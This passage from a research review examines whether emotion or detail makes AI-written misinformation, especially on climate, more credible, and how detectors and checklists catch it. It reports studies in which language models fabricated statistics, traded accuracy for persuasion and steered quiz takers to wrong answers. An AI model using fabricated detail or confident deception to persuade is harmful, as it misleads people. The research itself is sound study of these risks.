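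### Detail in conversation

The largest study of persuasion by AI is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025 by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In the UK, 76,977 people took part in three experiments with 19 language models. The models tried to persuade people to adopt positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The issues included climate change, according to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025).

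The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to people's moral values, or concentrate on facts and evidence.

The instruction to use facts shifted opinion the most, by 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points for the simple instruction. The next best instruction beat the simple one by 1.4 points. Appealing to people's moral values and deep canvassing, a technique that relies on listening and sharing personal experiences, both did worse than the simple instruction.

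The techniques meant to connect with people's values and experiences did no better than plain information, at least as these models used them. But none of the instructions was simply to write more emotionally, so this is not a direct comparison of emotion and detail.

Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation to see whether information explained the result. Conversations under the more persuasive instructions contained more of these claims, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested.

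The figure of 0.30 is a correlation between conditions, even though the models received randomly assigned instructions. A model that concentrates on facts may also sound more confident, organise its argument better or talk less about itself. Another experiment suggests that something besides the number of claims matters. A program that selected the replies most likely to change people's minds made the open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive, and their conversations contained 1.15 more claims. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of this gain.

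More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When told to concentrate on facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, and its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the settings that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated to be the most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation. Nearly seven of these (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

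True and false details seem to persuade about equally well, which gives an advantage to anyone willing to make details up. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a limited test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims were also not associated with more persuasion once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

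*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested fabrication more directly, but with far fewer people. Its 33 participants debated GPT-4o-mini on subjects such as space tourism and genetic modification. In one type of debate, the researchers told the model to use realistic-looking statistics and allowed it to invent them.

The model changed people's minds in its favour in 43.5% of the debates with this instruction and 42.7% of those without it. Each figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large benefit. The ordinary debates probably contained plenty of facts as well, in which case the experiment compared two kinds of detailed argument rather than arguments with and without detail.

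In one debate, a participant argued that companies should have to disclose more about their effects on the climate. GPT-4o-mini answered with figures on how much the reporting would cost the companies, which were unlikely to persuade someone who wanted to regulate them.

The model did best when three copies of it worked together, with one suggesting how to appeal to the participant, one supplying invented statistics and one writing the reply. This approach succeeded in 51% of debates, while arguments by human writers succeeded in 32%. But the human arguments were fixed texts that could not be adapted during the debate. The three-copy approach also changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether the statistics made the difference. Measured by average change in opinion, the human texts did slightly better than the ordinary AI debates.

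Results from conversations may not carry over to posts and articles. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested 200-word messages by GPT-4o, which shifted opinion by 6.1 points. They found that a conversation with the same model was 2.94 points more persuasive. In a conversation, the model can choose facts that answer a person's objections, whereas someone writing an article has to guess them in advance.

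### Certainty and polish as rival explanations

Language models may persuade people partly by sounding sure of themselves. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a quiz while chatting with a partner who steered them towards a right or wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn money by persuading them. Quiz takers could also earn money by answering correctly.

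When the partner argued for a wrong answer, people chose that answer 45.7% of the time if the partner was Claude and 35.4% if it was a human. The gap was smaller when the partner argued for the right answer (88.6% against 85.1%). This is clear evidence that an AI can mislead people more effectively than human volunteers can, even when both sides have something to gain.

Liu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to look for the reason for Claude's advantage, which in this analysis was about 7.9 percentage points, averaged over right and wrong answers. They multiplied how much more Claude used a feature by how strongly that feature predicted success. The credibility gap calculation works the same way, except that it takes the feature's effect from an experiment rather than a correlation.

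Words that express complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", accounted for about 1.4 of these points. Sentiment accounted for almost none, because Claude's messages were no more positive or negative than the human ones. This is some evidence that emotion isn't the explanation, although a sentiment score, like LIWC's tone score, can miss a mixture of positive and negative emotion.

The number of words accounted for an estimated 4.8 points, but the confidence interval ran from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat and the human persuaders wrote 14, so there was hardly any overlap for separating the effect of length from that of Claude's other differences. The analysis did not count names, figures or sources. Claude may have won partly because it had room to give more details, but Liu and colleagues' results don't confirm this or rule it out.

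The experiment by Wu and colleagues casts some doubt on the role of certainty in persuasion. They added confident phrases to some messages without changing the content, and these messages moved people's answers by an average of 13.2 points, compared with 15.6 for messages in a neutral tone. Because they controlled the wording, their result is better evidence about the effect of confident phrases than a correlation would be. Liu and colleagues' results for their second model, DeepSeek v3, also cast some doubt on this role, because the model used words of complete certainty more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

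People also became harder to fool. Claude's advantage over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, mostly because of questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. People might learn to distrust a propaganda account in the same way if they follow it for weeks, but not if they see only one post.

A text's general polish may also affect its credibility. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people read two texts about artificial sweeteners, one cautious and one assertive. Some read the originals, and others read versions that AI had rewritten many times in succession. Readers found the rewritten versions of both texts more credible, trustworthy and convincing, but their intentions to change their behaviour did not increase correspondingly.

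The researchers suggest that rewriting made the cautious text more assertive and polished the already assertive one. Johansen and Baumann found that AI rewriting tends to remove names and numbers from news. If it did the same here, the texts became more credible while losing detail, and fluency would explain the increase in credibility better than detail would.

### How the evidence for the two features compares

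The experiments differ in whether the content was false and whether people read a single text or had a conversation.

| Study | Feature | Content | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* | Emotion, mixed with taking sides | False news stories | Single texts | Less trust in emotional articles that supported the electric car story, but not in those that supported the dictionary story |
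| *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* | Data and expert quotations | False news stories | Single texts | Slightly more trust |
| Thurgood and colleagues | Type of emotion | Climate journalism | Single texts | No evidence of an effect on persuasion |
| Zhao and colleagues | Emotional subject matter | Factual, conspiratorial and partisan news | Single texts | More willingness to share |
| Danry and colleagues | Explanations | True and false headlines, with honest and deceptive feedback | Single messages | More belief in false headlines |
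| Wu and colleagues | Facts, sources and figures | Correct answers and opinions | Single messages | Larger change in belief |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Facts and evidence | Political arguments, partly inaccurate | Conversation | More persuasion |
| Timm and colleagues | Invented statistics | Arguments about policy and technology | Conversation | No clear effect |
| Liu and colleagues | Sentiment, length and certainty, measured afterwards | Right and wrong quiz answers | Conversation | Certainty linked to success, sentiment not a cause of Claude's advantage |

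The evidence for an effect is stronger for detail than for emotion. When researchers added information to messages in several ways, people usually believed the messages more or moved further towards the position they argued for. The main exception, the debates with invented statistics, was too small to be strong evidence against this. The effect appears in single messages and conversations, and with both true and false content.

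No experiment has shown that more emotional wording makes an AI-written falsehood more credible. This is partly because few experiments are suited to testing it, as most of the research compares different emotions or different subjects. Comparisons of emotional and neutral versions of false claims have had mixed results. The emotional versions were less credible in the headlines by Phillips and colleagues and in the electric car articles, but not in the articles about the dictionary.

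The evidence on detail also has gaps. None of these experiments held length constant while adding detail, so some of the effect may come from longer texts seeming more thorough. Most of them measured persuasion or changes in belief after advice from an AI, and only the work on expert quotations tested whether details make a false news article more credible to someone who reads it once.

Those quotations allow a rough estimate of how much detail could contribute to AI's advantage. Zhou and colleagues found added detail in 67.8% of GPT-3's texts. If each addition raised credibility as much as the data and quotations did, the average gain would be 0.678 × 0.26, or about 0.18 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is about 3% of the scale's range.

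Across 27 countries, Stefkovics and Gere measured an advantage for AI news of 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or about 2% of the scale. Detail could account for all of an advantage that small, even if it affects readers only weakly. But the estimate combines different models, subjects and kinds of detail, and the uncertainty about the quotations alone means the true gain could be close to zero or about twice as large.

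## What makes climate claims credible to readers

Findings about pandemic and political texts may not carry over to climate change, because many people already have firm views about it. Wu and colleagues found that AI messages most easily swayed people who did not already feel strongly about a claim. Studies of climate claims suggest that readers' existing beliefs and a claim's content usually matter more than its tone. Some evidence suggests that longer, more detailed climate falsehoods are more credible, but very little suggests that emotional ones are.

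### Readers who have already made up their minds

*Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements* reanalyses responses from 1,721 people in 12 countries. Everyone judged a set of climate statements, and some people, chosen at random, first read twenty real statements of climate disinformation. Conservatives were worse than liberals at recognising the false statements, and reading the disinformation made them less discerning.

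The Conversation's *Climate misinformation feels more true through repetition* (2024) describes research in which false claims about climate felt truer when repeated, even to people who support climate science. This fits the fluency explanation.

Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims, then rate the credibility of both the claims and ChatGPT's answers. Readers' characteristics explained the ratings better than features of the text did. People gave higher ratings if they accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change, already knew ChatGPT or were younger. Answers with more positive valence and greater semantic richness still tended to get higher ratings after Wang accounted for these differences.

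Valence and semantic richness are different from emotion and detail. Valence is how positive or negative a text is. Like LIWC's tone score, it doesn't measure how much emotion the text contains. Semantic richness is a broad term for how much meaning a text carries, and a text can be full of ideas without containing a name, figure or source.

The results are also correlational. People had their own conversations with ChatGPT, and someone who already trusts it may ask fuller questions and so get fuller, friendlier answers. In that case, trust would explain both the answers and the ratings. Because ChatGPT was assessing claims, its answers were more like fact-checks than misinformation.

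### What a claim asserts and how it argues

The CARDS categories sort climate claims by what they assert. Another scheme, FLICC, sorts them by how they mislead, and its name stands for five techniques of science denial:

- **Fake experts:** presenting unqualified people as authorities.
- **Logical fallacies:** drawing conclusions that don't follow from the evidence.
- **Impossible expectations:** demanding a level of certainty that science can't provide.
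- **Cherry picking:** choosing only the data that suit the argument.
- **Conspiracy theories:** explaining the evidence away as a secret plot.

Later versions of FLICC divide these techniques into more specific fallacies. To find the fallacy in a post, researchers write out each step of its argument, including any unstated steps. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* does this for the post whose author says they will believe in climate change once the elite stop building mansions on the coast. The unstated step is that if people who call for climate action behave inconsistently, their arguments must be wrong. This is an ad hominem fallacy, because it attacks the people instead of their arguments.

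*Testing the impact of fallacies and contrarian claims in climate change misinformation* (2026) reports an experiment for which researchers wrote 30 false Facebook posts, one for each combination of the five CARDS categories and six fallacies. The examples in this table are illustrations, not posts from the experiment.

| Fallacy | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | Distorts the facts or someone's position | "Scientists promised that all the ice would be gone by now." |
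| False equivalence | Treats two different things as alike | "Carbon dioxide in the air is no worse than the bubbles in lemonade." |
| Oversimplification | Leaves out what makes the subject complicated | "Plants need carbon dioxide, so more of it is good." |
| Red herring | Distracts with something irrelevant | "Carbon dioxide is only 0.04% of the air." |
| Cherry picking | Selects data that suit the argument | "It was cooler the year after the record." |
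| Slothful induction | Ignores relevant evidence | "Nothing shows that people are warming the planet." |

About 1,311 American adults each read one of the posts or were in a control group. Readers rated their post on accuracy, trustworthiness, believability, credibility and informativeness, which the researchers combined into one score. The type of fallacy made no significant difference to this score. The category of claim did, and readers found claims that climate solutions won't work the most credible.

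However, the differences between posts were small. Which post someone read explained only about 2.6% of the variation in scores, according to a summary of *Testing the impact of fallacies and contrarian claims in climate change misinformation*. Each combination of category and fallacy also had just one post, so the result for solutions rests on six posts and may partly reflect those examples. The three most credible posts claimed that there is no consensus on sea level rise, that China emits more and that polar bears are doing better, and the last of these isn't about solutions.

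Attacks on solutions may seem credible partly because they often contain something true. For example, China emits more carbon dioxide than any other country, and the claim misleads only if someone concludes that other countries needn't act. Claims like this are harder to reject than a flat denial that the planet is warming.

Readers may still respond to bad reasoning, despite the lack of an effect for fallacies. Flack, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change*, found fallacies in every contrarian claim they analysed, most often slothful induction, cherry picking and oversimplification. The Facebook experiment compared one fallacy with another, not with a sound argument, just as *Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles* compared one emotion with another. When Danry and colleagues compared valid and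 invalid explanations of a false verdict, people found the invalid ones less convincing.

Political ideology affected the ratings most when posts attacked solutions or climate scientists. The posts did not change climate beliefs overall, but posts about solutions lowered them among conservatives. Comparisons of AI and human climate falsehoods therefore need to match the texts by category and the readers by politics. If the AI texts mostly attacked wind farms and the human texts mostly denied warming, the AI texts could seem more credible even if both were equally emotional and detailed.

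### Length, expertise and popularity

The clearest sign that detail helps climate falsehoods seem credible comes from an experiment in *Online-endorsed misinformation about climate change*. Zain, Wen and Ittefaq (2025) showed 320 people false social media posts. The posts were long or short, seemed to come from an expert or not, and had many or few likes and shares. An expert's profile might have a title such as "Dr." or mention scientific experience.

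Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *What makes us (unwittingly) share climate misinformation online?* gives the average ratings on scales from 1 to 7:

| Feature of the post | Credibility without it | Credibility with it | Willingness to share without it | Willingness to share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent expert | 3.70 | 4.72 | 3.54 | 4.53 |
| Long message | 3.47 | 4.94 | 3.34 | 4.73 |
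| Many likes and shares | 3.45 | 4.97 | 3.13 | 4.94 |

In *Trust in Disinformation Narratives*, long posts scored 1.47 points higher for credibility than short ones, while including data and quotations raised scores by only 0.26 points. But the long posts were also more detailed, so the experiment can't separate the effect of detail from that of length. The sizes of these effects are also uncertain, because the 320 participants were split among eight versions of the post and only about 40 people saw each one.

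Length mattered much less when a post looked popular. If the groups were equal in size, the published averages imply these credibility ratings:

| | Few likes and shares | Many likes and shares |
|---|---|---|
| **Short post** | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| **Long post** | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Lengthening the message raised an unpopular post's credibility by about 2.1 points but a popular one's by only 0.9. A short post with many likes was about as credible as a long one with few. Someone spreading climate misinformation could therefore get much of the benefit of a detailed text by buying likes for a short one. Zain and colleagues also found that people were sometimes willing to share posts they didn't find credible.

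The expertise in this experiment belonged to the person posting, whereas GPT-3 put experts into the text itself. *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information* (Nohlen and Bruns, 2025) reports an experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that is closer to what GPT-3 did. Researchers tested seven persuasion techniques on 5,121 people in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland, adding each technique to both true and false claims about climate change.

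Black-and-white reasoning, which presents only two options, made people agree more with false claims. So did an appeal to authority that began "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment that". This wording names nobody and gives no evidence, much like the "some experts" in the false paragraphs that newer models wrote. Vague attributions may therefore make a false climate claim more believable without giving readers any detail they could check.

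Loaded language, the technique closest to emotional wording, was not one of the two. Nohlen and Bruns used a strict threshold because they were testing seven techniques, so they could have missed a small effect. Still, this was a direct test in a large sample, and emotional wording did not clearly make climate falsehoods more believable.

On average, the seven techniques reduced agreement with true claims but had no significant effect on false ones. The participants mostly accepted climate science, with 92% agreeing that climate change is happening, so agreement with true claims had more room to fall. The researchers also used one standard wording for each technique, which may have sounded more artificial than real posts.

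### Changing the style but keeping the facts

Detail and style usually change together, but Banerjee and Momsen (2025), in *(Un-)scientifically Spun*, changed the style while keeping the facts the same. They had ChatGPT write short texts about carbon dioxide that stressed its harms, stressed its benefits or reached no conclusion. They then asked it to restate the contents in a scientific or an unscientific style. The two versions were about the same length and gave the same number of facts in the same order.

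In autumn 2023, 2,346 Americans each read one text without knowing where it came from. Before and after reading, they rated how harmful current carbon dioxide levels are on a scale from 0 to 100. The median rating before reading was 70, so the table separates people at or below 70 from those above it. The last column gives the p-value for the difference between the two styles.

| Text stressed | Concern beforehand | Change, scientific style | Change, unscientific style | p |
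|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 70 or less | +10.7 | +11.7 | 0.63 |
| Harms | Above 70 | −0.4 | +1.4 | 0.083 |
| Benefits | 70 or less | −9.6 | −15.0 | 0.034 |
| Benefits | Above 70 | −22.7 | −25.7 | 0.38 |
| Neither | 70 or less | +3.5 | +1.9 | 0.22 |
| Neither | Above 70 | −1.9 | −1.5 | 0.72 |

Banerjee and Momsen conclude that an unscientific style moves people further toward what they already believe. For example, people who were initially less concerned became even less concerned after reading about carbon dioxide's benefits, and the unscientific version had the larger effect.

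The evidence for this pattern is weak. Only one of the six differences in the table has a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. For texts about benefits, the unscientific style had an extra effect of 5.4 points on less concerned readers and 2.9 on more concerned ones. These effects differ by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 4, so style may have affected both groups similarly.

The content of the texts mattered much more than their style. Those on the benefits of carbon dioxide lowered concern by an average of 18.5 points, and the unscientific style added only about 4 points. Even people who had been very concerned lowered their answers, from an average of 87 to 63. Beliefs about climate are evidently easier to shift than their strength suggests, at least when researchers repeat the question right after people read the texts. The texts had no significant effect on how much work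 people then did to raise money for carbon offsets.

An unscientific style is not necessarily an emotional one. Banerjee and Momsen did not define "unscientific" for ChatGPT, and they used a preliminary study to choose the pairs of texts whose styles seemed most different to readers. The unscientific versions could have been more emotional, simpler or chattier. The main experiment also measured persuasion rather than credibility, and it had no human-written texts for comparison.

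Climate deniers often choose a scientific style. AlphaGalileo's *Climate deniers' online strategy* describes an analysis of 17,848 posts from 2010 to 2023 that combined text and images. Climate deniers used graphs, diagrams and technical reasoning to look neutral and objective. Some human-written climate misinformation is therefore meant to sound unemotional, and a more emotional AI version might lose part of what made the original convincing. However, the analysis did not measure whether readers believed the posts.

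Wording in general may have only a weak effect. *More than scientists* compared the words in filmed climate messages with how motivated viewers felt afterwards. Characteristics of the speaker and setting, such as the speaker's age and attractiveness, explained over 21% of the variation in each viewer's responses to different messages. The LIWC word categories predicted little, though longer messages were slightly more motivating. Wording could matter more in text than on film because text has no visible speaker.

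### Expected and actual persuasion

People can be badly wrong about whether a climate article will persuade others, and warnings about AI misinformation often rest on such impressions. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) asked 795 Americans to predict how 60 real news articles would affect readers with different views. Climate sceptics expected the articles to make other sceptics more sceptical by about half a standard deviation, while people who supported climate action expected almost no change.

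The researchers then recruited 1,000 sceptics and assigned two-thirds to read one of the articles and the rest to read about an unrelated subject. The climate articles increased belief that climate change is serious and urgent by 0.23 standard deviations, the opposite of what sceptics had predicted. In the group as a whole, they did not affect support for climate policies, intentions to act or donations.

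The predictions also did not identify which articles would work best. This evidence is weaker because only about ten people read each article, too few to measure its effect precisely. The evidence for the average error is much stronger because it draws on all 935 people in the final analysis.

The articles were accurate and written by humans, so the experiment doesn't show how sceptics respond to AI falsehoods. But even people who shared the readers' views got the direction of the effect wrong, which is why one expert's impression of an AI text can't replace a test on readers.

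The experiment also weakens the idea that persuasion about climate depends on emotion. The articles changed readers' beliefs but had no significant overall effect on their positive or negative emotions. The strongest sceptics reported slightly more negative emotion, and their beliefs changed less. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that the weak emotional response may have made it easier for people to change their minds.

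### Rewording accurate headlines

Control over wording that could help a falsehood can also help accurate reporting. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon used Llama 3 to reword headlines of real articles to put off fewer sceptics. They tested the reworded headlines on 2,000 Americans, including 469 sceptics, who used an imitation social media site with 20 science headlines.

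Sceptics upvoted the reworded climate headlines 11 percentage points more often. They also bookmarked them 7 percentage points more often, but this increase was not statistically significant. Rewording did not change how much people trusted the article once they had read it. Reading an article moved people's beliefs slightly towards the scientific consensus, by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, whether or not its headline had been reworded.

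Emotion did not clearly explain the extra engagement. In a separate test, 302 sceptics had read each headline and rated how they expected to feel about the article. Headlines tended to gain more upvotes when rewording made sceptics expect to agree more with the article (r = 0.70). The correlations with expected positive and negative emotions were below 0.32 in size and not statistically significant, but a sample of only 28 headlines could easily miss a moderate link.

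Some of the rewording changed the claims as well as the style. One headline about how climate change was making aircraft turbulence worse and how studying birds could help became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies", which leaves out climate change. Sceptics may have liked the new version because it no longer contained the claim they rejected. Experiments that vary emotional wording risk changing the claim in the same way.

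The method also needed human supervision. Of 58 reworded headlines, the researchers dropped 11 that hadn't changed sceptics' expectations. A professional fact-checker rejected another 19 as not relevant or accurate enough, a check that someone spreading misinformation could skip.

### No dedicated comparison of AI and human climate falsehoods

No published experiment appears to focus mainly on comparing the credibility of AI-written and human-written climate falsehoods, but two broader experiments contain a little relevant evidence.

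Spitale and colleagues had too few climate tweets and readers to detect a small difference. *Trust in Disinformation Narratives* found no overall difference in trust, but its only climate story is about electric cars, a solution to climate change, rather than the climate itself.

The electric car articles also suggest that readers respond more to an article's position than to its emotional style. Readers trusted emotional articles less than neutral ones when the articles supported the false claim, but more when they opposed it. If emotional wording had the same effect everywhere, trust should have moved in the same direction both times.

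Researchers could now run a dedicated comparison fairly easily. *Blueprint of a smokescreen* (2025) provides climate disinformation statements that 503 British people have rated for trustworthiness, persuasiveness and their own willingness to share them. A language model could rewrite each statement with more or less emotion and detail without changing its claim, and new readers could rate the originals and the rewrites together.

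The hardest part would be recruiting enough sceptics. They made up 23% of the sample in the headline experiment. At that rate, a study would need more than 13,000 participants to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations among sceptics alone, compared with about 3,100 to detect the same effect among readers in general. Screening people for their climate views in advance, as Tohidi and colleagues did, would greatly reduce the number of participants needed to study sceptics.

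## Detecting AI-generated misinformation by software and by checklist

Social networks carry too many posts to test each one on a panel of readers, so platforms and researchers screen text with software, and journalists publish checklists that people can apply themselves. Tests of these methods can show whether emotion and detail affect detection. A program that has learned that falsehoods tend to be emotional should catch emotional AI text more easily, while detailed AI text should more often pass a checklist that includes looking for named sources.

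### Three tasks that sound alike

"Detecting AI misinformation" can mean deciding whether a text is false, whether a machine wrote it, or which claim it makes. The answers to the three questions can occur in almost any combination, as these made-up climate examples show.

| Text | Misleading? | Machine-written? | CARDS category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's accurate summary of a sea level report | No | Yes | None |
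| A person's post that a cold morning disproves global warming | Yes | No | It is not happening |
| An engineer's article arguing that carbon capture is unproven | Not necessarily | No | Solutions will not work |
| A language model's invented story that Arctic ice has doubled | Yes | Yes | It is not happening |

Even a perfect detector of AI writing would be poor at detecting falsehoods. Suppose AI wrote 400 of 1,000 posts and people wrote the other 600, and that 100 of the AI posts and 150 of the human posts are false. Flagging every AI post would catch only 100 of the 250 false posts, and three-quarters of the flagged posts would be true.

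In an experiment reported in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), readers judged the origin and truth of AI-generated texts separately, and were more accurate about truth. With false texts, they were right about the origin 58.6% of the time and about the truth 75.1% of the time. With true texts, the figures were 44.6% and 65.8%, so readers thought a person had written them more often than not. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) criticises experiments that only ask whether a text is "real" or "fake", because an AI paraphrase of a true story isn't misinformation.

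Software has become very good at recognising AI writing. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose language models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts, as did Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Progress has been fast. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right about who wrote the prose 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 94% of the time.

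The models did less well when a person supplied the ideas and a machine wrote the text. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the AI prose in 81% of these texts, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-written ones, partly because the test counted even very light AI editing. GPT-3's COVID-19 texts and the rewritten articles on DC Weekly are closer to this mixed case, because the underlying stories came from people. The documents averaged 751 words, so the results may not hold for short posts. The scores don't measure whether a model can tell that a text is false.

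### A COVID-19 classifier and GPT-3's falsehoods

Four measures are common in tests of programs that look for falsehoods:

recall = falsehoods flagged ÷ all falsehoods

specificity = acceptable texts left unflagged ÷ all acceptable texts

precision = falsehoods flagged ÷ all texts flagged

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. It runs from 0 to 1, though some researchers multiply it by 100.

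Zhou and colleagues tested a classifier on 500 falsehoods they had generated with GPT-3 and 500 written by humans. None of these texts had been used to train it. The classifier was based on COVID-Twitter-BERT, a language model trained on tweets about the pandemic, and had outperformed 165 other teams' entries in a 2021 competition to detect false COVID-19 posts, with an F1 of 0.987.

| Author | Caught | Missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
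|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 498 | 2 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 0.998 |
| GPT-3 | 473 | 27 | 0.946 | 1.00 | 0.972 |

The difference in recall is very unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier still caught nearly 95% of the AI falsehoods, but it missed over 13 times as many AI falsehoods as human ones.

The perfect precision is not informative, because the test contained no true texts for the classifier to flag by mistake. A program that called every text false would have scored 1.00 on all three measures. The test shows that the classifier missed more AI falsehoods, but not how well it could tell them from accurate AI text.

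Zhou and colleagues found that the AI-generated texts the classifier missed were more authoritative and less sentimental than those it caught, with fewer words like "kill" and "die". Many read like public health announcements, and 21 of the 27 missed texts mentioned an authority such as the government or the World Health Organization. Although GPT-3's texts were more emotional than human ones on average, these findings don't fit the idea that emotion helps AI falsehoods get past detectors.

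This is only suggestive, since it rests on 27 texts. The study doesn't report how many of the 473 caught texts mentioned an authority, and "government" was one of the words most typical of GPT-3's texts in general. Other features may also have helped the missed texts escape detection. Thirteen of them mixed in factual statements, and some had complicated sentences. One combined ordinary advice to wear a mask with the false detail that sick people should wear it with the blue side out and healthy people with the white side out.

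### The journalists' checklist

The same study tested a checklist based on the work of the American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel. They advise readers to ask who the sources are and why to believe them, what the evidence is and how it was checked, and what other explanations are possible. Zhou and colleagues turned these questions into features that a coder could look for, then compared 120 pairs of human and AI falsehoods, half of them news and half posts.

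This table gives the percentage of texts with each feature. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the human and AI texts.

| Feature | All: human | All: AI | News: human | News: AI | Posts: human | Posts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 36 | 43 | 40 | 57* | 32 | 30 |
| Establishes a source's credibility | 14 | 28* | 12 | 38* | 17 | 18 |
| Gives statistics | 5 | 14* | 2 | 15* | 8 | 13 |
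| Gives testimony from an authority | 13 | 26* | 7 | 32* | 18 | 20 |
| Refers to a document, photo or recording | 28 | 24 | 42 | 37 | 13 | 12 |
| Acknowledges alternatives or uncertainty | 1 | 19* | 2 | 23* | 0 | 15* |
| Sounds assertive | 11 | 32* | 10 | 22 | 12 | 42* |

AI texts were about twice as likely as human texts to establish a source's credibility and to quote an authority, but this difference came only from the news items. In posts, human and AI texts hardly differed on either feature, so GPT-3's extra detail may depend partly on whether it is asked to write news.

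Acknowledging alternatives was more common in both news and posts, but it doesn't always make a falsehood more believable. One AI text said that the Grenon family, who were selling a bleach as a cure, might believe in their product, then advised against using it and suggested seeing a doctor. A coder would count that as acknowledging an alternative, even though it works against the false claim.

These results weaken the advice to look for sources and balance, at least when people only check that those features are present. The coders counted a source's credentials whether or not they were real, so an invented professor at a real university would pass. The advice works better if people look the sources up, since invented ones are still easy to check. Zhou and colleagues did not test this use of the checklist, and no ordinary readers tried either use.

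Checking a text for these features may still help a little. How much depends on how often true texts have them, which the comparison can't show because it included only false texts. Suppose 60% of true texts establish a source's credibility. Finding that feature would then multiply the odds that a text is true by 60/14, or about 4.3, if the alternative were a human falsehood, but by only 60/28, or about 2.1, if it were one of GPT-3's. The checklist would also flag most of the AI texts, since 72% did not establish a source's credibility and 81% did not acknowledge an alternative.

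### Are AI falsehoods harder to detect?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether AI-generated misinformation is harder to detect than human-written misinformation, mainly because they trained and tested their detectors differently. In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) found that AI falsehoods were usually harder to catch than human-written ones. They took false political news from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, and had ChatGPT paraphrase it, rewrite it to be more convincing, or expand its opening sentences into a new article. Ten people recruited online judged samples of the texts, as did GPT-4, which had no special training for the task.

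| Version of the falsehood | Caught by people | Caught by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human original | 40.7% | 48.6% |
| Paraphrased | 38.4% | 41.7% |
| Rewritten | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Expanded from opening sentences | 21.4% | 22.0% |

For the last two versions, Chen and Shu tried to make the news more convincing by asking ChatGPT for a style that was "serious, calm and informative" rather than emotional. People caught far fewer of these texts, and they caught fewest of the expanded articles, for which ChatGPT had to supply its own material. This pattern fits the idea that detail makes falsehoods believable and emotion doesn't, but the rewriting changed other features too, and ten people are too few to settle the matter.

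On false celebrity news, however, GPT-4 caught only 4% to 5% of items, whether a person or ChatGPT had worded them. On political news, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its score on the expanded articles from 22.0% to 41.6%, but it still did better on the human originals. As in the COVID-19 test, Chen and Shu's AI texts were all false, so the percentages measure recall. Low scores could come from trusting all well-written text more or from being fooled by AI falsehoods in particular.

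*Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models* (Su, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) found that AI falsehoods were easier to catch than human ones. The researchers trained ten detectors on true and false news written by humans and false news written by AI. One detector, RoBERTa-Large, caught 99.9% of the AI falsehoods about celebrities but only 78% of the human ones. They then had ChatGPT paraphrase true news, and the same detector correctly accepted just 24% of it, compared with 81% of true news written by humans.

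The other detectors also did badly on AI-worded true news, accepting between about 28% and 60% of it as true. Every AI text in their training data was false, so they could score well on that data by labelling anything in ChatGPT's style as fake, and in effect they learned to detect AI writing instead of falsehood.

By a rough calculation, such a detector's warning is weak evidence that an AI article is false. If half of the celebrity news is true, a human article flagged by RoBERTa-Large has about an 80% chance of being false. For a flagged AI article, the chance is only about 57%, because the detector also flags most of the true AI articles.

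Adding AI-paraphrased true news to the training data largely fixed the problem. RoBERTa-Large then correctly classified 91% of the true AI-paraphrased news about celebrities, and its score on false news written by humans rose from 78% to 84%. Nearly all the other detectors also improved on both kinds of news.

The findings are compatible. A detector trained without AI falsehoods may miss more of them, as the COVID-19 classifier did, while one whose AI training examples were all false may flag too much. Neither result measures how well AI text deceives people, so a drop in a detector's recall isn't evidence that readers find the text credible.

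### Changing the style or the sentiment

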